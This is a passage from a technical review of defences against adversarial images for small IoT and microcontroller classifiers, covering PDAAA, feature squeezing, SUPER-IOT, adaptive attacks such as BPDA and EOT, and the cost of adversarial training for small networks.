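Adversarial-PGD is adversarial training with PGD examples. Adversarial-Network is Wang and Yu's own method, which trains the classifier against a second network that learns to produce perturbations. *Adversarial Dual Network Learning With Randomized Image Transform for Restoring Attacked Images* (Yuan and He, 2020) introduced Adversarial-Dual-Network, which applies a random transformation to break up the attack's pattern and then restores the image with a trained network.

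PDAAA leads by 1.55 percentage points on FGSM but trails the best rival by almost 60 points on PGD. Wang and colleagues report the FGSM lead as 2.45%, which doesn't follow from their figures. Their PGD figure also differs slightly from the 21.33% in their main results.

More seriously, the rows measure different things. Wang and colleagues present them all as defence success rates, but the figures for Adversarial-PGD and Adversarial-Network match Wang and Yu's results, except for one that should read 74.04% rather than 75.04%. Those results are accuracies over the whole test set, including images that the attack failed to change. *Ensemble Generative Cleaning with Feedback Loops for Defending Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reprints the same four figures, with the correct 74.04%, as accuracies under black-box attack. The figures for Adversarial-Dual-Network are presumably also accuracies over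 the whole test set.

The attack in question was also a weak one. Wang and Yu made the adversarial examples on a substitute network and transferred them to the network under test, with a budget of 8 levels. The substitute was a copy of Adversarial-PGD trained from a different random start. They tested an undefended network on the same examples:

| Network | Clean images | FGSM, transferred | PGD, transferred | FGSM, direct | PGD, direct |
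|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.59% | 77.13% | 75.06% | 57.31% | 1.32% |
| Adversarial-PGD | 75.30% | 57.73% | 55.72% | 47.63% | 41.16% |
| Adversarial-Network | 91.08% | 77.23% | 74.04% | 72.81% | 44.28% |

Against the transferred examples, the undefended network did as well as Adversarial-Network and far better than Adversarial-PGD. The figures Wang and colleagues borrowed are therefore almost no evidence of how well those two defences work. Adversarial-PGD probably did worst because adversarial examples usually transfer best between networks trained in the same way.

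Wang and Yu's direct attacks, computed on each network itself, are a much better test. Both defended networks kept more than 40% accuracy under PGD, while the undefended network's accuracy collapsed. PDAAA's estimated accuracy under BIM is lower, at 27% to 34%, even though BIM is very similar to PGD and the BIM attack took no account of the filter. The networks and settings differ, so the comparison is only approximate.

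PDAAA's FGSM examples came from a direct attack on the classifier, which is harder to resist than a transferred one, but the very large budget makes the result hard to compare with others. The 1.55-point lead is meaningless because the measurements differ so much.

### The claimed saving of 50%

Wang and colleagues also claim a reduction of half, but they inconsistently describe what is halved as the cost of model training in the abstract, computation time in the list of contributions, and training time in the results. They report no timings for PDAAA or any rival method.

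Neither reading makes much sense. PDAAA needs no additional training, so it should save all of the extra computation that a defence with additional training requires. At inference, it adds a search of up to 40,000 network runs per image, whereas adversarial training adds none and a cleaning network adds a few. The cleaning method in *Ensemble Generative Cleaning with Feedback Loops for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, for instance, sent each image through its cleaning network three times during training and worked best with three or four passes.

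The 50% figure may come from the discussion of related work, where Wang and colleagues write that defences that change a network's structure almost double the complexity of training. Avoiding a doubling would save 50%. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the figure is first given for the resources used in training and why no measurements accompany it.

PDAAA uses far more computation to choose which pixels to smooth than it saves by smoothing fewer of them. Averaging the neighbours of one colour pixel takes about 24 additions, so smoothing a whole CIFAR-10 picture takes about 25,000 and smoothing only 100 pixels takes about 2,400. That saves about 22,000 additions, but PDAAA may run the network 40,000 times to find those 100 pixels, and a single run of even a small image classifier takes far more arithmetic than smoothing the whole picture.

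### The search on a microcontroller

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, provide timings that give a sense of what the search would cost on a small device. They attacked 8-bit networks on three microcontroller boards and measured how long each board took to answer a query. Their CIFAR-10 network was a small ResNet from a standard benchmark for such devices. The last two columns below apply their timings to PDAAA:

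| Board | 50,000 queries | One query | One generation (400 runs) | Full search (40,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUCLEO-F401RE | 3.4 hours | 0.24 s | 98 s | 2.7 hours |
| NUCLEO-G474RE | 1.8 hours | 0.13 s | 52 s | 1.4 hours |
| NUCLEO-H743ZI2 | 0.5 hours | 0.04 s | 14 s | 0.4 hours |

The time for the full search is an upper bound for a network of similar size, because PDAAA stops as soon as a candidate changes the label. For the fastest board, the bound may also be somewhat too high, because each query used a new camera frame and the camera delivered at most 30 frames a second. The board may therefore have spent part of the time waiting for frames. PDAAA works on a single stored image and would avoid this delay.

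The search may stop within the first few candidates if the network's confidence is low, because one of them may change the label, but it may run to the end without finding anything if confidence is high, as it should be on most clean images. Most of a device's inputs are clean, so the overall average search length is likely to be closer to the bound than the average on attacked images. Wang and colleagues don't report either average.

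Memory is a second obstacle. The search keeps 400 candidates, each with five numbers per pixel, and each number fits in one byte for a CIFAR-10 picture. Ten pixels per candidate take a manageable 20,000 bytes, but 100 pixels, the setting that produced the 84.26%, take 200,000 bytes, which is more than the 128 KB of memory on a typical microcontroller.

A gateway would do better, but a full search would still take about 100 seconds and 200 joules per image on Google's Edge TPU, which classifies nearly 400 images a second with a compact vision network. A server's graphics processor can evaluate many candidates at once, so a server is probably the only place where PDAAA could keep up with a camera. Even there, processing one image a second would require up to 40,000 network runs a second.

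PDAAA needs most of this computation because it avoids gradients. *An Eye for an Eye* (Hong, Hong and Kong, 2022) also uses each pixel's influence on the output, but takes it from the gradient. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every pixel, in place of thousands of trial runs. The gradient map and the image then go together into a network trained to restore the picture. However, someone has to train that network, which PDAAA was meant to avoid, and the device has to be able to compute gradients. The method is not a direct successor to PDAAA, but it is the closest later relative and a more practical use of the same information.

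### Attackers who know about the filter

Wang and colleagues computed every adversarial example on the classifier alone and then applied the filter. They did not test an attacker who knew about the filter.

Such a test can greatly change the result. *Ensemble Generative Cleaning with Feedback Loops for Defending Adversarial Attacks* describes a defence that repeatedly cleans an image and feeds the result back into the cleaning network. Without the feedback, the defended classifier had 78.46% accuracy under PGD but 19.37% under BPDA, an attack that substitutes an approximate gradient for the parts of a defence that have none. With the feedback, accuracy under BPDA was 85.77%. A researcher who tested only PGD would have judged the version without feedback reasonably strong.

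PDAAA has no useful gradient either, because its search is random and each pixel is either selected or not. But an attacker could do without a gradient. *GenAttack* (2018) reports that an attack using only the model's outputs succeeded against image filters that block gradients. Against one randomised filter, it succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, although it could change each pixel value by up to 0.15, or 38 grey levels.

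Against PDAAA this approach would be slow, because every query triggers a new search, and a thousand queries could take 40 million runs of the network. The delay gives some protection if the attacker can only query the service, but very little if the attacker has a copy of the classifier, because ordinary PGD is then enough. In the published results for CIFAR-10, PGD examples made without accounting for the filter still defeated it nearly four times in five, so an attacker who learned that a service used PDAAA would only need to avoid FGSM.

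### When filtering is worth it

Wang and colleagues report their networks' accuracy on clean images before adding the filter, but not after. Of the missing measurements, this one matters most in ordinary use, because the filter also runs on clean images.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that are adversarial examples capable of fooling the unprotected model. Suppose the filter corrects $G$ percent of these and lowers accuracy on all other inputs by $\Delta$ percentage points. The filter then raises overall accuracy only if

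$$pG > (1-p)\Delta, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{\Delta}{G + \Delta}$$

With PDAAA, $G$ is the defence success rate, about 84 against FGSM and 21 against PGD. Its $\Delta$ is unknown, but other defences give some idea of the range. Wang and Yu's own method lowered clean accuracy by about half a point, and adversarial training with PGD lowered it by 16. The cleaning method in *Ensemble Generative Cleaning with Feedback Loops for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, which is closer to a filter, lowered it by 2.7. The table gives the share of attacked inputs above which filtering would pay:

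| Assumed loss on clean images | If all attacks were FGSM (G = 84) | If all attacks were PGD (G = 21) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 2 points | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| 5 points | 5.6% | 19.2% |

The PGD column is more realistic because an attacker can choose the method and the FGSM results depend on a very large perturbation budget. If the filter loses 2 points of accuracy on clean inputs, it improves overall accuracy only when more than one input in twelve is a working adversarial example, and few devices are likely to face that many.

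Overall accuracy weights all errors equally, though they often aren't equally bad. If an error caused by an attack is $w$ times as bad as an ordinary one, the condition becomes $pwG > (1-p)\Delta$. With one attack per thousand inputs and a loss of 2 points, $w$ would have to exceed about 24 against FGSM and 95 against PGD. Values that high are conceivable for a door lock, where a successful attack lets a burglar in and an ordinary mistake usually makes a resident try again. But on the fastest of the three boards, the resident would wait about 14 seconds for a single generation of the search and more than 20 minutes for a full search.

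## Fixed image filters in front of an unchanged model

A fixed filter applies the same operation to every image, which takes little computation and avoids the search that makes PDAAA so slow. It may round the pixel values, smooth them or compress the picture, and the existing model then classifies the result. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes one of the simplest versions. The method is based on the idea that images store far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker many small changes to choose from. "Squeezing" removes some of that detail, so that many slightly different images become the same one.

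### Rounding, medians and JPEG

Bit-depth reduction stores each pixel with fewer bits. For $i$ bits and a pixel value $v$ between 0 and 1, the filter computes

$$q_i(v) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\bigl((2^i - 1)\,v\bigr)}{2^i - 1}$$

Four bits allow 16 values, which lie 17 grey levels apart on the 0–255 scale. This is what happens to three invented pixels when an attacker changes each by 4 levels, about the size of the FGSM changes that Xu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10:

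| Original | Altered | Original, rounded | Altered, rounded | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 124 | 119 | 119 | 0 |
| 200 | 196 | 204 | 204 | 0 |
| 125 | 129 | 119 | 136 | 17 |

Rounding erases the first two changes but makes the third four times as large, because 125 and 129 lie on opposite sides of the midpoint between two permitted values. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, warns that a poorly built squeezer can enlarge a perturbation in this way. If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 4 crosses a midpoint in 4 cases out of 17. It becomes 17 in those cases and 0 in the rest, so the average change is still 4. On average, therefore, rounding wouldn't weaken an attack on a linear model, though it would add noise.

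Rounding works much better on handwritten digits, because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A one-bit filter turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white, so it removes a change of 0.3 from any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8.

A median filter slides a small window across the image and replaces each pixel with the middle value in the window. In the grey-wall example from the section on progressive filtering, the median replaces the bright dot with 100, just as PDAAA's average does. If the attacker also alters a neighbouring pixel, the median is 101, whereas the average is 118.75. An attacker has to control five of the nine pixels to be sure of controlling the result. But like PDAAA's average, the median can't remove a change that shifts the whole window equally. The filter also damages clean images by erasing lines one pixel wide, because such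 a line fills only three of the nine pixels in the window.

Xu and colleagues measured several filters on 100 CIFAR-10 images per attack, and on the normal test images for clean accuracy. Their attacks included two by Carlini and Wagner that search for the smallest change producing a chosen wrong label, one measured by the L2 norm and the other by the L0 norm:

| Filter | Clean | FGSM | BIM | Smallest L2 change | Smallest L0 change |
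|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 5-bit rounding | 94.55% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 0% |
| 4-bit rounding | 93.11% | 21% | 29% | 84% | 7% |
| 2×2 median | 89.29% | 38% | 56% | 87% | 88% |
| Non-local means | 91.18% | 27% | 46% | 84% | 11% |

(Non-local means averages similar patches from a wider area of the picture.)

Four-bit rounding recovers most of the smallest-L2 examples but very few of the FGSM ones, roughly as the averaging argument predicts. Only the median filter works against the L0 attack, which changes about 2% of the pixels by large amounts. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) attributes the high scores on the right of the table to attacks that change the image as little as possible, which leaves the filter little to undo. The attacks that look most sophisticated are therefore the easiest to filter,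 unless the attacker has planned for the filter.

JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds frequencies instead of pixels. It splits the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by an entry in a table, rounds the result and reverses the process. Kurakin and colleagues found that even very heavy compression, at quality 10 out of 100, undid at most 30% of successful FGSM attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels. One likely reason is that the standard JPEG table discards details that people don't notice, but a network may be sensitive to different details. A later defence, Shield, varies the table at random across the image, and another, Feature Distillation, redesigns it for neural networks.

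### Counting the operations

A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, and a 3×3 median filter needs the median of nine numbers for each. A well-known method finds it in 19 steps, each of which compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The table sets this beside one pass of an illustrative small network with seven convolutional layers, counting only multiplications for the network:

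| Operation | Count |
|---|---|
| 3×3 median filter, 19 steps for each value | 58,368 |
| First layer, 3 colours to 16 channels at 32×32 | 442,368 |
| Two layers with 16 channels at 32×32 | 4,718,592 |
| Two layers with 32 channels at 16×16 | 3,538,944 |
| Two layers with 64 channels at 8×8 | 3,538,944 |
| Network total | 12,238,848 |

The filter adds about 0.5% to the count. Its share of the running time is probably higher, because some microcontrollers can multiply several 8-bit numbers at once but have to compare them one by one. Even a few percent would be small next to PDAAA's 40,000 network runs. Memory isn't a problem either, because the program can filter the image row by row and keep unfiltered copies of only two rows, or 192 bytes. Bit-depth reduction takes even less computation, at one table lookup per value.

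### Comparing predictions before and after

Xu and colleagues didn't recommend using a single filter alone. They wanted to use the filters as a detector, on the principle that squeezing should barely affect the prediction for a clean image but should greatly change it for an adversarial one. The detector runs the network on the original and on the squeezed image, then adds up the differences between the two lists of probabilities:

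$$\mathrm{score} = \lVert f(x) - f(x_{\text{squeezed}})\rVert_1$$

The score runs from 0 to 2. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. If squeezing changes these to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the score is 0.20. If it changes them to 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, the score is 1.50. With several filters, the detector uses the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it. For CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.14, so the detector would accept the image in the first case and reject it in the second.

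Their best combination of filters detected 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is an average over eleven attacks, most of which make very small changes or alter few pixels. Detection rates were lower for FGSM (21%) and BIM (55%).

Detection also takes much more computation than filtering. The CIFAR-10 detector uses three filters and therefore runs the network four times per image, which takes about a second on the slowest of the boards that Huckelberry and colleagues timed. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a camera that classifies one image a second would raise around 4,300 false alarms a day. A drone that returned to base at every alarm, one of the responses Xu and colleagues suggest, would usually turn back soon after takeoff.

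### SUPER-IOT

In *Toward Secure and Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Dependable IoT Systems*, Qiu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) designed a filter, SUPER-IOT, for constrained devices. They assume that the device only collects pictures and that a server runs the model, which the owner may have bought and can't modify. Only the first of the filter's three steps runs on the device.

1. **Dropping pixels.** The device divides the image into 8×8 blocks and sets a random share $r$ of the pixels in each block to zero. With $r = 0.1$ this is about six pixels per block, or 96 in a CIFAR-10 picture.
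2. **Rebuilding them.** The server estimates the missing pixels from the rest of the block. Natural images usually need only a few strong wave patterns per block, so the server looks for pixel values that keep the total strength of the patterns low.
3. **Removing noise.** The server applies a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail, and shrinks the weak details towards zero.

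To rebuild a pixel, the server tries a slightly higher value and a slightly lower one, applies the DCT to both versions of the block, and compares the sums of the absolute pattern strengths:

$$\mathrm{grad} = \frac{\lVert F_{+}\rVert_1 - \lVert F_{-}\rVert_1}{2\Delta}, \qquad p \leftarrow p - \mu\,\mathrm{grad}$$

Here $p$ is the pixel's current value, $\Delta = 0.03$ is the trial change and $\mu = 0.02$ is the step size. If the sums are 5.06 and 5.00, the gradient is 1 and the server lowers the pixel by 0.02. It repeats this for all missing pixels until the picture almost stops changing, which took 20 rounds in the published example. The program treats any pixel with a value of zero as missing, so it would also rebuild pixels that were black in the original scene.

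The wavelet step subtracts a threshold of about $\sigma^2/\sigma_x$ from the size of each detail, where $\sigma$ is the estimated noise and $\sigma_x$ measures how much the real details vary. For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.02 and $\sigma_x$ is 0.05, the threshold is 0.008. A detail of strength 0.050 then shrinks to 0.042, and one of 0.005 is set to zero because it is below the threshold.

Qiu and colleagues describe the added work on the device as negligible but give no timings. The claim is plausible, because choosing 96 positions and writing zeros to them takes far less work than a median filter. Rebuilding takes more work, though a server can easily handle it. At 20 rounds it needs about 11,500 DCTs per picture, or some 12 million multiplications with the usual row-by-row method, roughly as many as one pass of the small network above.

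They did measure the amount of data sent. Before compression, it falls in proportion to $r$, by 10% at $r = 0.1$ and by 25% at $r = 0.25$. Random black dots would probably make the picture harder to compress, so a camera that already sends JPEG files might save no data. The server also needs a record of which pixels are missing. At one bit per pixel, this would take 128 bytes for a CIFAR-10 picture, over a third of the 307 bytes saved by dropping a tenth of the pixels.

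On clean CIFAR-10 images, the unfiltered network had 92.27% accuracy. Some of the six attacks reduced accuracy to zero, and the filter restored much of it. With $r = 0.1$, SUPER-IOT did better than the filters Shield, Feature Distillation and Pixel Deflection against three attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the network. Against FGSM, BIM and PGD, it did better than Pixel Deflection but slightly worse than Shield and Feature Distillation, which Qiu and colleagues say lose too much accuracy on clean images. Each figure in their test of different values of $r$ is an average over only 100 images, so a true accuracy of 80% could easily be measured as 75% or 85%.

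The perturbation budgets were also very small. FGSM and BIM could change a pixel by up to 0.005, or 1.3 grey levels out of 255, and PGD by up to 2.6 levels, compared with the usual 8. SUPER-IOT already worked against the three smallest-change attacks at $r = 0.01$, where the device drops at most one pixel per block, so most of the protection there probably comes from the noise removal.

Qiu and colleagues assume that the device, the link and the server are trustworthy, and that the attacker is an outsider who alters physical objects or puts spots on the camera lens. A sticker covers a solid patch of the image. If the device drops a tenth of the pixels in that patch, the server rebuilds them from their neighbours, most of which also show the sticker, so the sticker should largely survive. The experiments used digital perturbations and did not test stickers.

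### Optimising through the filter

Qiu and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows both the model and the filter. But in their experiments, they generated the adversarial examples using only the model, then filtered them. They left adaptive attacks to future work.

Attackers could bypass feature squeezing within months. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes adversarial examples that keep their wrong label after both rounding and median smoothing. The attack also makes the predictions before and after squeezing agree, which keeps the detector's score below the threshold. An early version of the detector had been 99.74% accurate against attackers who did not account for it.

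Two general methods followed. The first is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), the approximate-gradient attack from the previous section. The attacker runs the image through the real filter $g$ and the network $f$, but when computing the gradient pretends that the filter did nothing:

$$\nabla_x J\bigl(f(g(x)), y\bigr) \approx \nabla_z J\bigl(f(z), y\bigr)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

In the rounding example, the filter turns a pixel of 125 into 119, and the network's gradient at 119 shows that a brighter pixel would raise the loss. The attacker adds 4 to the original pixel, making 129, which the filter rounds to 136. The change of 4 levels reaches the network as a change of 17. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can therefore choose perturbations that the filter will enlarge.

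The second method, expectation over transformation (EOT), deals with random filters. The attacker applies the filter many times with different random choices and averages the gradients:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x J\bigl(f(g_j(x)), y\bigr)$$

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* used the same averaging to make solid objects that fool a classifier from many angles. SUPER-IOT drops any given pixel about one time in ten, so in 30 runs the pixel is kept about 27 times. The attacker can't predict which pixels the device will drop next, but only needs a perturbation that works for most sets of dropped pixels.

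*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) explains that BPDA relies on the filtered image being close to the original. Filters normally keep the two close because a model loses accuracy on clean inputs if it receives a very different picture, but this also makes them easy to attack. The images that SUPER-IOT rebuilds are also close to the originals, with an average error of less than about 8 grey levels in the published example.

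*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used these methods in 2018 to defeat several filters, including JPEG compression. According to *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019), the attacks reduced many of the defences to 0% robust accuracy. In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found that newer defences also failed, often because their designers had tested them poorly, or not at all, against adaptive attacks.

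### A reply from the filter designers

Han Qiu and a partly different group responded with a new filter. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, in *An Efficient Preprocessing-Based Approach to Mitigate Advanced Adversarial Attacks*, first published in 2021, accept that earlier filters fail. In their introduction they even group SUPER-IOT with the gradient-hiding defences that BPDA and EOT broke, although they report no test of it. Their comparison does include Pixel Deflection, its closest relative, which replaces a few random pixels and then uses the same kind of wavelet denoising. These are some of the accuracies they list, partly from their own experiments and partly from earlier work:

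| Filter | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | BPDA | 0% |
| Shield | BPDA | 0% |
| Pixel Deflection | BPDA | 0% |
| Feature Distillation | BPDA | 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | EOT | 0% |
| The new filter | BPDA and EOT | 58% |

Their solution is to change the picture so much that an attacker can no longer succeed by treating the filter as if it did nothing. The filter first rounds DCT coefficients using a table based on the frequencies where adversarial and clean images differ most. It then stretches or squeezes a grid laid over the picture by random amounts, which drops 20–30% of the pixels in an ImageNet photograph and moves more than 90% of them. With the filter, the network correctly classified 95 of 100 clean images, all of which it had classified correctly without it.

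The attacks aimed at one particular wrong label and reached it on only 7% of the images, but 42% of the images were misclassified. An attacker who would accept any wrong label had therefore already succeeded on many of them, and an attack designed for that goal would probably push accuracy below 58%.

The approximation was also crude for this filter. Once the random amounts are fixed, stretching a grid only copies or blends pixel values, so an attacker can compute the gradient of that step exactly and needs to approximate only the rounding. The attacker could differentiate through many random grids, treating the rounding as if it did nothing, and average the gradients. Qiu and colleagues instead either ignored the whole filter or trained a network to imitate it. They mention approximating just part of the filter as a possible future attack. Until someone runs that attack, 58% is best read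 as a generous upper bound.

*One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* found a similar pattern with a filter that adds its own perturbation to each input before classification. Accuracy under attack rose as this perturbation grew, and BPDA succeeded when the filter took too few steps. This kind of robustness seems to require large changes to the image, a lot of computation, or both.

### When a cheap filter still helps

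Filters that need little computation still work well against perturbations that weren't designed to withstand them. Some people add adversarial noise to their photographs so that image generators can't learn their faces, and here filtering is the attack rather than the defence. *Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four such methods and found that two standard smoothing filters, applied one after the other, removed the protection from all of them. Only one of the methods was designed to make its noise hard to filter. This evidence is only suggestive for classifiers, because the study did not test adaptive attacks on them.

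For an IoT device, such an attacker might be someone who reuses adversarial images made for a popular public model. The break-even formula from the previous section shows when filtering would pay. Applied to the figures of Xu and colleagues, with the lowest defence success rate consistent with them, it gives:

| Data and filter | Loss on clean images | Attack | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
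|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1-bit rounding | 0.10 points | BIM | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit rounding | 1.73 points | Smallest L2 change | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit rounding | 1.73 points | BIM | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | 5.55 points | BIM | 9.6% |

The filter that removes the most perturbations from colour photographs also reduces accuracy on clean images the most, so attacks must be more frequent to justify using it than to justify the other filters. Black-and-white digits are the clear exception. A camera that reads the numbers on a utility meter could round every pixel to black or white with almost no loss of accuracy, and would benefit even if only about one input in a thousand were an attack. An attacker who knew about the filter could still defeat it. Xu and colleagues point out that an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51 looks plain grey to a person, but one-bit rounding can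 turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants.

A filter can also help against attacks that another defence fails to stop. Xu and colleagues tested an MNIST network, adversarially trained for perturbations of up to 0.3, against perturbations of up to 0.4. Its accuracy fell to 14.84%, while an ordinary network with one-bit rounding scored 87.60% and the two defences together scored 94.21%. The attacks were not designed to counter the rounding, but the rounding added almost no computation.

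## Adversarial training for small networks

Adversarial training changes the network's weights before the product ships and adds no computation on the device. There is no separate filter, so an ordinary white-box attack on the finished network needs no changes to account for the defence. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey of machine learning on microcontrollers that lists adversarial training among the defences light enough for such chips.

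### The objective and its cost

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replace each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in S} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr]$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so the training program approximates it with PGD. For each batch of images, it takes $K$ PGD steps, each of which needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. It then runs one more forward and backward pass on the altered images to compute the gradient for each weight, and updates the weights.

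By Danskin's theorem, a training step that uses the gradient at the worst-case image lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold here, partly because PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training.

Each update takes $K+1$ forward and backward passes instead of one, as *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) points out. Seven attack steps therefore cost about eight times as much as ordinary training, and ten steps about eleven times. (*Fast is better than free* (2020) gives a factor of $K$ because it leaves out the final pass.)

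The time adversarial training takes was a serious obstacle in 2019, when *Adversarial Training for Free!* reported that seven-step training of a wide network on CIFAR-10 took about four days on one graphics card. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the smaller ResNet-18 with PGD on the same images in just under two hours. For networks small enough to run on a device, the increase in training time is less of a problem than the multiplier suggests.

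### Cheaper ways to train

The simplest way to reduce computation is to attack with a single FGSM step, which takes two backward passes per update. Another is "free" training, which uses one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, then updates both at once. It trains on each batch $m$ times in a row, strengthening the perturbation each time. To keep the total work constant, it divides the number of epochs (passes through the training set) by $m$. With $m = 8$, 200 epochs become 25.

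Pan and Yao compared more than twenty such methods on one architecture, with the same training schedule and no extra data. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes stronger relatives of PGD and one attack that uses no gradients, which helps to expose gradient masking. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8 levels:

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Time |
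|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 min |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 min |
| "Free" training | 75.20% | 44.34% | 33 min |
| LIET, a newer single-step method | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 min |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training. Pan and Yao write that they applied it to every method, but they list PGD both with and without it, so the plain PGD row presumably lacks it. "Free" training matches only plain PGD, the weaker of the two. LIET comes within half a point of PGD with weight averaging in little more than a third of the time, which is a more convincing result.

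LIET also scored 56.69% under ten-step PGD, almost seven points more than under AutoAttack. Robust accuracies measured with PGD alone may therefore be several points too high.

### How single-step training can collapse

Single-step training sometimes fails suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained ResNet-18 with plain FGSM, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. In a rerun with more frequent measurements, the drop took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Accuracy on clean images rose at the same time, and the network still resisted FGSM.

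Suppose, for example, that the loss on an image is 0.2 at first, 2.5 after a shift of 3 levels along the gradient's sign, and 0.1 after a shift of 8. FGSM takes the full step of 8 and reaches a loss of 0.1, so the training has almost nothing to correct. PGD takes small steps and reaches the peak at 3. The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few such examples, whose loss falls when the attack should raise it, appear before the collapse.

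Pan's measurements explain why training doesn't recover by itself. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness, so minimizing that loss does little to move the weights back. A weak test can also miss the collapse, since the collapsed network still had 86% accuracy under PGD with only three small steps.

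*SORA* (2026) groups earlier remedies into random starts, adaptive step sizes and extra penalty terms. Random starts are unreliable. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the robust accuracy of FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of more than five points across three runs.

Pan's own remedy is to check PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch and reset the weights to their running average if accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best. The average survives a collapse because each batch contributes only 0.05% to it, so the 75 batches of a collapse make up less than 4%. The timing of the reset still matters a great deal. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch later and finished with 7.94% robust accuracy instead of 50.61%.

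Two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset collapsed, and none of the four with it did. But only one of the four runs with the reset triggered it, and Pan calculates that four successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The reset also can't rescue plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights.

These runs took about an hour each, compared with two hours for PGD, and reached nearly the same robust accuracy. A manufacturer that trains one small network and copies it onto thousands of devices has little reason to risk a collapse to save an hour. The time saved matters more to someone who trains many networks or much larger ones.

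### Why small networks lose more

A robust network has to assign the same class to every version of an image within the perturbation budget. If each training image is a point, the permitted changes form a box around it. A straight line that separates two classes of points may still cut through some of the boxes. A boundary that avoids every box has to bend more, which requires a larger network.

Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on MNIST, starting with a network that had two filters in one layer and four in the next, then repeatedly doubling its size. Small versions classified digits accurately after ordinary training, but when trained against PGD, they gave every image the same label.

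The starting network has roughly 13,000 weights, far fewer than a microcontroller can store, so this failure may not affect every network on such a chip. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained a three-layer network on MNIST. If nothing shrinks the image between layers, the network would have about 560,000 weights and, at 8 bits per weight, would fit in 1 MB of flash storage. Its accuracy was 98.35% on clean digits and 91.17% under PGD with a budget of 0.3. With 80% of the weights set to zero, its accuracy was 98.33% on clean digits and 89.59% under the same attack.

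Those results come from software simulation, and the attack was fairly mild. Dangarikar and Merkel used PGD with 40 steps. Mądry and colleagues' larger MNIST network scored 93.2% under that many steps, but 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. The zeros save memory only if the program stores the remaining weights in a special format. Unexpectedly, when broken memory left more than about a fifth of the weights stuck at zero, the accuracy of adversarially trained networks fell noticeably faster than that of ordinary networks, though few devices in that state would still be in use.

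Colour photographs are much harder. This table compares phone-sized networks with a large one on CIFAR-10, where the standard budget is 8 levels:

| Network | Approximate size at 8 bits | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, from 2021 | 36 MB | 63.38% |
| ResNet-18, distilled | 11 MB | 52.46% |
| MobileNetV2, distilled | 2 MB | 50.86% |
| ResNet-18, PGD with weight averaging | 11 MB | 50.49% |

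The large network's figure comes from *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), and the distilled networks' figures come from *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026). Distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce a larger "teacher" network's output probabilities, rather than only the correct labels. In robust distillation, the student is trained on adversarial examples.

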